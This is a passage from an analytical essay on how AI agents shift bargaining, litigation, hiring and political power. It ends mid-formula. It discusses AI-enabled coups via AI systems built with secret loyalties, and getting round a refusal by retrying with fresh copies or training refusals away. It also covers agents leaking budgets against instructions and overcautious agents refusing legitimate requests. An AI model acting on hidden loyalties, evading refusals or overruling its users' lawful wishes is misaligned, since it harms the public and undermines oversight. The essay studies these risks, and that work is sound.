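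Agents could also help people bargain as a group. Krier suggests that 10,000 residents could quickly agree on a joint price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. Without agents, organising so many people might cost more than the pollution does.

A homeowner might hold up the whole deal by naming an absurd price. To prevent this, Krier proposes that homeowners privately enter the lowest price they would accept from a developer. Software then combines the figures into a single offer and pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. But if the software adds up the figures and divides the payment equally among ten owners, someone who exaggerates by $1,000 still gets an extra $100 whenever the developer accepts. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they name, which would make exaggeration more expensive.

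Making bargaining easier also doesn't settle who has to pay whom. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them, but if it has a right to pollute, they must pay the factory. Krier accepts that this affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because they need cash. Krier thinks existing law should be the starting point and democratic politics should decide on changes, so agents would reduce the need for government rules without replacing them.

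Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious about who would benefit. They point out that many economists expected online search to eliminate price differences between shops, but it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to shopping agents with more confusing prices, or charge individual customers more once they know what those customers want.

### Competing for a fixed prize

If two people are competing for something only one of them can have, cheaper effort does not create more of it. A standard model from economics, the Tullock contest, shows what can happen. Suppose the tenant puts in effort *x* and the landlord effort *y*, and the tenant's chance of winning is their share of the total:

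*p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*)

Let *V* be the value of the prize, *a* the tenant's cost for each unit of effort and *b* the landlord's. The tenant chooses *x* to maximise *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *ax*, and the landlord does the same for his side. Each stops when another unit of effort costs as much as it adds to their expected winnings:

*Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *a* and *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = *b*

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x*/*y* = *b*/*a*, so the tenant's chance of winning is *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). Each side spends *Vp*(1 − *p*).

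Suppose the prize is the $1,200 deposit and a unit of effort, say one sentence of argument, costs either side $1 without an agent. An agent makes effort three times cheaper:

| Who has an agent | Tenant's chance | Each side spends | Total spending | Sentences the court receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | $300 | $600 | 600 |
| Only the tenant | 3/4 | $225 | $450 | 900 |
| Both | 1/2 | $300 | $600 | 1,800 |

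After costs, the tenant can expect $300 if neither side has an agent and $675 if only the tenant has one. The landlord's expected gain falls from $300 to $75, so he has a strong reason to get an agent too. Once he does, each can expect $300 again, minus any agent fees. Apart from those fees, they spend as much as before but produce three times as many arguments, all of which the court has to read.

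In this model, only effort affects who wins. Suppose instead that the tenant has good evidence, which makes each of their sentences three times as persuasive as the landlord's. If the two sides have equal costs, the tenant wins three-quarters of the time, with or without agents. Giving both sides the same agent therefore doesn't erase the advantage of a better case.

Websites and the developers of AI agents are already in a contest of this kind. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites check for automated visitors, developers make their agents look more human, and websites respond with more checks. Each side has to keep spending just to maintain its position.

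### Job applications

In hiring, lowering the cost of applying also attracts more applicants. In the same model, *n* equal applicants each have a 1/*n* chance of winning and can expect to gain *V*/*n*² before paying the fixed cost of applying. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 more to each applicant than their alternative. If the fixed cost is $100, people will keep applying until there are ten applicants. If agents cut it to $25, there will be 20 applicants. Each applicant's chance falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and the employer has twice as many applications to read.

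The increase in job applications seems to be large. In June 2025 The New York Times reported in "Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés" that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. AI may not have caused all of this increase, since more people apply when jobs are scarce.

An applicant can benefit from help that others lack. Emma Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers in an online labour market and found that those who received software help with their résumé writing were 8 per cent more likely to be hired. As in the contest, this advantage should shrink once everyone has the same help.

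Applications may also become less informative. In "Making Talk Cheap" (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs. Employers used to prefer applicants who tailored their letters, because the effort was a sign of ability and interest. After AI writing tools arrived, that preference disappeared. Using a model of this market, Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters gave employers no information about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This would be a loss even if the total number of jobs stayed the same, because employers would be making worse choices.

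Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to take effort, such as applying or posting. A small fee would deter people from sending hundreds of careless applications, but it would also deter unemployed people who can't afford it. Employers could also use AI to assess more people. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which some job seekers did better when interviewed by an AI system than by a person. If a good interview costs an employer very little, employers no longer have to rely on cover letters to screen applicants.

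### Courts

US courts provide the best evidence on volume. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of these cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them.

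The timing suggests AI played a part. The increase was largest in case types where much of the work is telling a clear story, such as civil rights complaints, and almost absent in specialised fields such as patents. An AI detector found AI-written text in 1 per cent of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. But AI tools became available to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group without access, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved the cause.

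Courts now have more cases and more to read in each one. By the second quarter of 2025, a typical case with a self-represented party had 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Together, the extra cases and longer dockets raised the number of such entries per court by 158 per cent. The share of cases that ended within 180 days hardly changed, so courts have so far absorbed the extra work without obvious delays.

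There is less evidence that AI helps people win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that showed signs of AI writing with others from the same period. The AI group cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. Yet courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the AI group's completed cases and 53.6 per cent of the others. Among the few cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent in the AI group and 8.4 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

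This doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may be more likely to use AI, and more of the AI group appeared to be suing for the first time. AI use also grew over the period, so the AI group's cases were probably more recent on average. Many recent cases are still open, and those that have ended are more likely to have been dismissed early.

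The contest model therefore predicted the increase in the courts' reading better than it predicted who would win. One reason may be that drafting is only part of a case. A well-written complaint doesn't help if the court has no power to hear the claim or the plaintiff misses a deadline. Many defendants also have lawyers, who can use AI too.

More people may still win in total. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017. If 4 per cent win and their cases increase from 20,000 to 40,000 a year, the number of winners rises from 800 to 1,600 and the number of losers from 19,200 to 38,400. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose, but the defendants in those cases have to pay for a defence.

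Institutions differ in how easily they can turn people away. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about five times its usual number, an increase its editor blamed on AI. Federal courts can't close to new filings, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that some federal judges want courts to adapt their case management and provide safe ways to use technology, rather than restrict access.

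Length limits could help without excluding people who can't pay. Suppose the court in the contest over the deposit accepts at most 300 sentences from each side. With agents on both sides, it receives 600 sentences instead of 1,800, total spending falls from $600 to $200, and each side still has an even chance. The limit has to leave enough room for the relevant facts, and it doesn't reduce the number of cases.

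### Complaints and appeals

Complaint systems often rely on most people not complaining. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, the health policy organisation KFF examined insurance plans sold through the US government's website. Insurers denied about a fifth of claims for care within their own networks. Customers appealed fewer than 1 per cent of these denials, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the denials they appealed.

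If agents made appeals almost effortless, many more people might get money they were owed. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims. At the current rate, about ten customers appeal and four or five win. If 300 appealed and only a fifth won, because the extra cases were weaker, 60 people would benefit. The insurer would lose the money those customers gained, but the outcome would still be an improvement if it should have paid them originally.

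ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for denial, and that its doctors signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. When a company already handles claims in bulk, an agent that writes appeals for customers may reduce the company's advantage rather than start an arms race. But if the insurer's software also answers the appeals, customers may need someone independent to decide them.

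In April 2025 the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, began charging firms that bring complaints for customers a fee that depends on the result. After its first ten cases each year, a firm pays £250 a case, or £75 if the complaint succeeds. People who complain for themselves still pay nothing. The fee was a response to firms that bring complaints in bulk, not to AI agents in particular. Unlike a flat fee, it discourages weak complaints more than strong ones. But if an AI agent files a complaint in the customer's own name, the ombudsman may not be able to tell that the customer had help.

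### When the landlord has an agent

Suppose the landlord's agent answers the tenant's letter within a minute, disputes the cleaning and refuses to pay. The tenant has lost the advantage of being the only one with an agent, but may still be better off than before agents existed. A tenant who would not have pursued the claim alone would have recovered nothing. In the simple contest, they now have an even chance of winning $1,200 and an expected gain of $300 after costs.

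The tenant's evidence may matter more than either agent's skill at writing letters. The lease requires the landlord to itemise deductions within thirty days, but he sent no list. If that makes the tenant's case three times as persuasive, they have a three-quarters chance of winning with evenly matched agents. Each side would spend $225, leaving the tenant with an expected gain of $900 − $225 = $675 and the landlord with an expected loss of $900 + $225 = $1,125.

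Any settlement between $675 and $1,125 would therefore leave both of them better off than fighting to the end. If their agents can agree on a figure in an afternoon, the two sides save the $450 they would have spent fighting. This is the kind of mutual gain that Krier and Shahidi and colleagues have in mind, even though the deposit itself is fixed.

The agents still have to divide the $450, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that patience could make a large difference. A tenant who needs the money by Friday for a deposit on their next flat has good reason to settle for little more than $675. If their agent mentions the deadline, the landlord's agent can hold out for that figure. The tenant should therefore tell the agent to keep the deadline and their lowest acceptable figure private. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, some agents revealed their budgets despite being told not to unless necessary,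 so it would be safer not to give the agent information it doesn't need.

If landlords expect most tenants to file claims, they may also withhold fewer deposits. The threat of a claim deters little when a landlord who loses only has to return what he already owed. Many US states therefore let tenants recover two or three times the deposit if the landlord withheld it in bad faith. These penalties have little effect while few tenants sue, but they could become a serious deterrent if any tenant could file a well-supported claim in an evening.

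## How agents reduce the need for other people's cooperation

Suppose a company that owns 5,000 flats wants to keep part of every tenant's deposit by inventing cleaning charges. Without AI agents, it needs clerks to write the letters, a bookkeeper to record the charges and managers to supervise them. It has to pay these people and persuade or order them to take part, and any of them might refuse, resign or tell a tenants' association. AI agents could write all 5,000 letters in an evening, and the owner might not need anyone else's help.

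Armies, governments and large companies have depended on the cooperation of many people, which gave those people some influence over what their leaders could do. AI agents extend the agency of the people they act for by removing this dependence, but those whose cooperation is no longer needed may lose that influence.

### The chance that nobody refuses

If a plan needs *n* people and each has a chance *q* of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is

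(1 − *q*)^*n*

If a plan needs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 13 per cent. If AI agents replace 90 of them, that chance rises to about 82 per cent, even though the remaining ten are as likely to refuse as before. The same calculation applies to leaks, using the chance that each person talks instead of the chance that they refuse.

The formula assumes that people decide independently. If all 100 belong to a union and decide together, there is only one decision, so the chance that nobody refuses is 98 per cent. But if the union refuses, the plan stops, whereas a leader can often work around one reluctant clerk. People may also be more willing to refuse if they expect support. If that raises each person's chance of refusing from 2 to 5 per cent, and they still decide separately, the chance that none of the 100 refuses falls to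 0.6 per cent.

Refusal is a much weaker check when people are easy to replace. If the company can ask a second clerk whenever the first refuses, a job goes unfilled only if both refuse, which happens 0.04 per cent of the time. The chance of filling all 100 jobs is then about 96 per cent. Replacing people is less effective against leaks, because those who refused still know about the plan.

Copies of an AI agent tend to refuse or comply together, so they resemble a union more than a crowd of strangers. But the user can reword the request and try again with a copy that has no record of the first refusal. An agent that refuses 95 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of refusing 50 independent attempts in a row.

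### When officials and soldiers refused

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. Nixon needed only one of the three to comply. Even so, the refusals alerted the public that something was wrong. Within two weeks Nixon agreed to hand over tapes he had been withholding, and his administration appointed a new special prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

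Refusal had a more direct effect in Moscow in August 1991, when opponents of reform detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not carry out the assault, and several army commanders were also unwilling. Although the plotters had plenty of soldiers, too few would fire on the crowd outside the building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

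Many rulers have found enough people to carry out brutal orders. The Dutch East India Company found soldiers to kill or enslave the people of the Banda Islands, and twentieth-century dictators found staff for their secret police. Rulers can recruit loyal people, punish those who refuse and divide the work so that nobody feels responsible for the result. Refusal therefore seems to work best against sudden, plainly illegitimate orders that depend on people the ruler has not had time to select. But rulers may decide against giving an order because they expect refusals. Such decisions leave little trace, so the historical record may understate how much the prospect of refusal restrains rulers.

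### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if leaders no longer needed people who could refuse. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even dictators rely on many people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going.
2. These people can refuse, so anyone who wants to seize power has to win over enough of them.
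3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, and someone could build it to obey a single person.
4. That person could then seize power, and keep it, without anyone else's support.

An AI system might be openly loyal to one leader. For example, a head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers might never specify what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might instead tell its AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to the systems that later run weapons. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

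Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions were sometimes enough if other forces stayed out. An elected leader might not need soldiers. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack staff, but with cheap AI labour a leader could investigate every political opponent for minor offences. Strikes would put less pressure on such a leader, since AI could do the strikers' work.

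The events in Moscow in 1991 support the first two premises. The third is a forecast about AI that surpasses top human experts and can do physical work through robots. In late 2026, AI agents can do a lot of office work but cannot physically seize a parliament building, so the misuse of government offices is a nearer danger than a robot army.

Someone also has to make the AI loyal. For now this would take engineers, who could refuse or tell a journalist. Forethought accepts that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would be very difficult with the AI of 2025, but it worries that AI will take over AI research too, so that these engineers are no longer needed. The fourth step also assumes that nobody else has comparable AI. If courts, legislatures and rival companies have it, they may be able to detect or resist the plot, so the report treats exclusive access as a danger in itself.

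### Gradual disempowerment

A coup requires someone who wants power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it from them. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
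3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads, since a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its wealth to influence the law.
6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to survive.

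Taxes show how the third claim might work. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, so a government that taxes wages loses money if its people are ill, badly educated or on strike. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would lose much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' consent. AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens for force, since even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies.

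Leaders who would rather keep people involved may feel that competition prevents it. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind a rival whose army reacts faster. People could also lose their say while keeping or even increasing their wealth, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

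Some evidence suggests that people can keep their influence after a state stops depending on their work. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. Most pensioners do not work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are reluctant to cut their benefits. But Norway still needs its teachers, police officers and taxpayers, and pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day. There has been no direct test, because no state has yet been able to do without nearly all its people.

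*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer now than it did in January 2025. The claim that competition will defeat attempts to keep people involved is more doubtful. Countries could require human judges, police officers and tax inspectors by law. Using human judges puts a country at little disadvantage against others, whereas an army that waits for human approval might lose a battle. People may therefore keep their place in courts much longer than in warfare.

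### Unequal access to agents

Differences in access to AI agents could shift power even before AI replaces most work. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides these differences into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability covers whether someone can get an agent and whether they can use it, given its price, their language and their skills. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability and the tools an agent can use. Someone with a weaker model can lose money in a negotiation without noticing, but an intelligent agent without access to the user's bank account may be less useful than a simpler one with access.

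The number of agents a person has matters because agents can work in parallel. Sharp and colleagues liken using many agents to directing a workforce rather than owning a better tool. A landlord with 1,000 agents could monitor every rival's rents, contest every complaint and draft a response to every planning proposal, while a tenant with one agent would have to choose which tasks to give it. But the advantage grows more slowly than the number of agents because similar agents tend to repeat one another's work, so a varied group can do better than a larger group of near-copies.

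Agents could also reduce inequality, for example by filling in benefit claims for people who find the forms overwhelming. Sharp and colleagues think basic agents will probably become widely available, but that inequality will continue in the most valuable uses. People with little other help may also depend on their agents most, which makes an outage or a bad agent worse for them.

Equal access to agents would still not replace the influence people get from being needed. Suppose a company employs 200 people to manage its flats. If they walk out over the invented cleaning charges, the company can't collect rent or arrange repairs. If agents do the work of 190 of them, those 190 can no longer stop the company by withholding their labour, even if each has an excellent agent at home to help them complain, sue or start a rival business.

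### What small groups gain

People's plans often depend on others who can refuse to cooperate, such as employers, investors, publishers and landlords. Suppose a tenant wants to publish an investigation of false deductions by landlords across a city and needs an analyst, a lawyer, a web designer and a funder. If each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is about 6 per cent. If agents do the analysis and build the website, the tenant needs only the lawyer and the funder, and the chance rises to 25 per cent. An analyst who rents from one of the landlords might also worry about being evicted for helping, while an agent has no home or job to lose.

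The same mechanism that helps the company with its false letters can also help people get past gatekeepers, who have often turned people away because of prejudice, caution or a lack of contacts rather than because their plans were bad. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could shift the balance of power between individual users and the firms and institutions that set the terms of online life. They also think agents could help people leave a service together, which is hard to organise when everyone is waiting for someone else to go first.

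Small groups gain most from agents when the work is mainly handling information. Agents can replace a publisher's staff more easily than a hospital's. A government or large company also owns things that agents don't provide, such as police stations, warehouses and land. But people still guard and run most of these things, and they can restrain the owners by refusing to cooperate.

Small groups, too, can use AI agents to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A criminal would once have needed skilled accomplices to develop such attacks, and any of them might have gone to the police.

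### Whether cheap models spread power

Capable models are cheap and widely available. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the price of a leading Chinese model as $2 per million tokens (often words or parts of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that reads five million tokens and writes half a million in a day would cost $10 for input and $5 for output, or $15 in total.

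Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, so people can run it without the company's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models released since 2024 were also roughly two to six months behind at launch, so the gap has neither closed nor grown steadily.

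Other measures give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills in a struggle for power.

The faster AI improves, the more a delay matters. METR estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, an open model 93 days behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, which is enough for most letters and many business plans. If the length doubled every month, the same delay would limit the open model to tasks about an eighth as long as the leader's.

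The public gap also leaves out models that laboratories have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and Forethought says that companies use models internally for months before releasing them. If a laboratory's private model is three months ahead of its public one, someone with the best open-weight model is about six months behind the laboratory's own staff. Wide access to models a few months behind the best public ones therefore gives people some protection against the laboratory's customers, but less against the laboratory itself.

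Computing power is a more lasting source of inequality. Downloading a model's weights costs little, but each running copy uses chips and electricity. At $15 per agent per day, a person spending $15 a day can run one agent, while a company spending $1.5 million a day can run 100,000. Sharp and colleagues add that once the weights are public, engineering skill also limits who can use them well. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. People elsewhere can rent it, but a government could restrict their access.

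How much computing power matters depends on what people are trying to do. Someone who wants to publish an investigation or run a small shop needs enough agents for that task, and it doesn't matter much that a large company has more. In a contest, the outcome depends on how much computing power each side has relative to the other. In the simple model of the deposit dispute, a party that can put in ten times as much equally persuasive effort wins ten times out of eleven. Cheap models therefore free people from gatekeepers more reliably than they protect them from powerful opponents.

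### Agents that refuse, officials who sign and wider access

Developers could keep refusal as a check by building it into AI systems. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade an AI company's security or give an AI a secret loyalty. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and governments would buy military AI from several providers so that one compromised model could not control most of the weapons. If such training worked reliably, it could be a stronger check than human conscience, because every copy would refuse and AI has no family or salary to threaten.

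But people who control a model can often train its refusals away. Forethought notes that technical staff routinely retrain models for research, and any such retraining could produce a model that ignores its original rules. Anyone with an open model's weights can try the same. Rules for an agent's behaviour therefore restrain a model's ordinary users better than they restrain the people who control it.

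A second safeguard is to require human approval for the use of public powers. Forethought suggests requiring orders from several people to use large groups of autonomous weapons, possibly with a court able to veto them, or putting separate groups under different officers. Similar rules could cover arrests, tax investigations and the cancellation of benefits. If ten officials must approve an unlawful order and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the order goes through about 11 per cent of the time.

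These officials need protection from dismissal. If the leader can replace each official who refuses once, the chance that the order goes through rises from 11 to 66 per cent, because each replacement is another chance to find someone who will comply. Nixon found Bork this way, after two other officials had refused his order. The officials also need time to understand what they are signing, and few enough requests that they don't start approving them out of fatigue.

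Wide access is meant to ensure that nobody gets far ahead, because powerful AI is more dangerous in one person's hands if nobody else has it. Forethought would share different abilities with different groups. The public would generally get AI that is good at planning and strategy, those who protect critical systems would get hacking abilities first, and several public bodies would oversee military research, which would not be widely released. The Firefox test shows why the report does not recommend releasing everything, since some abilities are dangerous even when everyone has them.

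Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled, as a matter of justice, to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some can afford more. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private services. They warn that a single official provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Having one would also give the government influence over the agent its critics use, so subsidies that people can spend on any qualifying agent seem safer.

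### Refusal and faithful service

An agent that can refuse carries out its user's wishes less reliably, and it will sometimes refuse for bad reasons. Suppose a tenant's heating fails and local law allows them to withhold rent until the landlord repairs it. An overly cautious agent that wrongly treats withholding rent as illegal may refuse to write the letter, and the tenant then loses the use of a legal right.

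Because serious abuse is rare, even a low error rate can make an agent refuse far more legitimate requests than abusive ones. Suppose 10 of a million requests come from people trying to seize or abuse power, and an agent refuses 99 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It would refuse about ten abusive requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. In a ministry of defence or an AI laboratory, a larger share of the dangerous requests could do enormous harm, so it would be worth tolerating many more wrongful refusals there than in a personal agent. A duty to refuse should therefore be strictest where an agent exercises public power or helps to build other AI systems.

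Requiring agents to follow the law also does not fully substitute for a conscience. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, officials had to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and some northern juries refused to convict those who had helped them escape. An agent that always followed the law would have assisted the slave catchers. But an agent that followed its own moral views would give great influence to the company that trained it, which could gain a veto over an elected government.

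Even the law can be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Forethought considers three options for what AI should follow in such cases. Following what the people who wrote its rules intended gives them too much power, following what an official committee would decide could let the committee stage a coup, and following its own reading of the text invites people to search for loopholes. Forethought suggests testing a huge number of difficult cases in advance, but this would only help with cases that somebody thinks of.

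An agent could also report a request instead of just declining it. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup, much as a human accomplice might go to the authorities. In a military system, this could restore some of the risk of leaks that automation removes. In a personal agent, the ability to report users would make people afraid to confide in it, and a mistaken report could harm an innocent user. If an agent openly declines to help the tenant who asks about withholding rent, and explains why, the tenant can still consult a lawyer or use another agent.

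## Whether agents can be trained to increase people's power

Developers usually train an AI assistant to work out what its user wants and then pursue it, which goes badly if the assistant guesses wrong. Some researchers want to train it instead to expand what the user can achieve, and leave the choices to the user. This requires a numerical measure of a person's power, and researchers disagree about what to count.

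### Measuring power in bits

In "Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control" (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the largest possible mutual information between someone's actions and the state of the world some steps later.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a remote control has one button to open a door and one to close it, and a person is equally likely to press either. If the buttons always work, knowing which one the person pressed settles whether the door is open, which is worth 1 bit. If the door does the opposite one time in ten, the press is worth about 0.53 bits. If the door ignores the remote, it is worth nothing. Empowerment is then

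*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

where *A* is the person's actions, *S* is the later state and *I* is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over every way the person might choose their actions, so empowerment measures what they could do and not what they usually do. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out, the pattern of actions that gives the maximum is not the one that an agent seeking empowerment would follow.

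When every action has a definite result, empowerment is simply log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of different outcomes the person can choose among. Suppose a person can reach any of four rooms, and a locked door leads to four more:

| What the assistant does | Rooms the person can choose among | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 bits |
| Unlocks the door | 8 | 3 bits |
| Takes the person to whichever of the eight rooms they name | 8 | 3 bits |
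| Always takes the person to the best room | 1 | 0 bits |

If the assistant always picks the best room, the person may well end up in a better one, but nothing they do affects which room they get. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward.

Delegating a task does not reduce a person's empowerment as long as the result depends on what they ask for. Suppose an agent handles a tenant's dispute over a 1,200-dollar deposit. If it will settle, sue or drop the claim as the tenant instructs, the tenant can choose among three outcomes, or about 1.6 bits of empowerment, even if the agent does all the work. If it recovers the full deposit whatever the tenant says, the tenant gets the money but has 0 bits of empowerment.

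### From opening doors to writing code

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) presents an assistant designed to help when a person's goal is unclear. A robot that guesses which room someone is heading for may open the wrong door, while one that maximises their empowerment opens the doors that give them the most places to go. Du and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to use this idea successfully with real people. Calculating empowerment took too much computing, so they used a substitute based on how widely the person's possible end states vary. Their assistant could not outperform one that knew the person's goal, so the method is most useful when the goal is hard to infer.

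Empowerment also rewards an assistant for creating options that the person would never use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actual behaviour affects later states, rather than the most it could affect them. Assistants trained this way were able to help in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in a grid with obstacles.

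*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. A programmer typing predictable code has little influence over how the program turns out, so Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They used a language model to estimate how likely each stretch of an existing program was, given the code before it, and trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. The training required no human ratings.

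In one test, a second language model stood in for the programmer. Its success rate on difficult problems was on average 192 per cent higher, or nearly three times as high, with assistants trained this way than with conventionally trained ones.

Eighteen people then worked with two assistants without knowing which was which. One used the new method, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions:

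| Result in the study with people | Trained to empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. Judging by the figures, they also accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21. The assistant seems to have been less intrusive, which is valuable, but these measures don't show that people achieved more with it. The tasks were also competition puzzles rather than ordinary programming.

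Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could similarly take an action automatically when they can predict that the user would take it. This is riskier than completing code, because a predictable decision can still be important. If 95 per cent of tenants in a similar position would accept $900, the tenant's acceptance carries only about 0.07 bits of information, so an agent trained this way might accept for them. But $300 is at stake, so it would be worth asking the tenant first.

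### Choices that serve no goal

Counting the outcomes a person can reach treats them all as equally worth having. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which this goes badly wrong. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets them reach any of the four goals. Another blocks all four but gives them seven switches that control nothing they care about.

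With the board, the person has eight options at each step: flip one of the seven switches or do nothing. Over three steps, that makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful assistant, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or never reach any, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the board, even though the person could then reach none of the goals.

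The measure would still fail if it counted only final states instead of whole histories. After three steps, the switches could be in any of 64 arrangements, but the useful assistant allows only five final states.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they intended. Suppose an agent's "accept" button rejects an offer and its "reject" button accepts it. The tenant's choice still determines the result, so the mutual information is a full bit, the same as if the labels were right. A tenant who discovered the swap could work around it, but one who trusted the labels would get the wrong result every time. In a similar example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, two interfaces both score 0.9 bits, although people reach their goals 90 per cent of the time with one and never with the other.

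Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid both problems by counting goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate the probability *p*(*g*) that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for human mistakes. The person's power is

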